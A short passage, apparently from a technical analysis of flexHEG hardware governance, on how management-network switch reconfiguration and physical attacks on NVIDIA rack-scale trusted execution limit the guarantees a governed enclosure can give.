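The walls also don't stop an operator from changing the switches' routes over the management network. This doesn't matter if the limit is a whole rack, because all the accelerators inside are allowed to work together. If the limit is smaller, the enclosure would have to block outside commands to the switches or accept only those the guards had approved.

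The rack-scale trusted execution environment that NVIDIA advertises for Vera Rubin doesn't imply the kind of physical enclosure that flexHEG requires. NVIDIA excluded sophisticated physical attacks from the protections of its Hopper and Blackwell systems, and the owner of a governed rack would have the time and access to attempt them.
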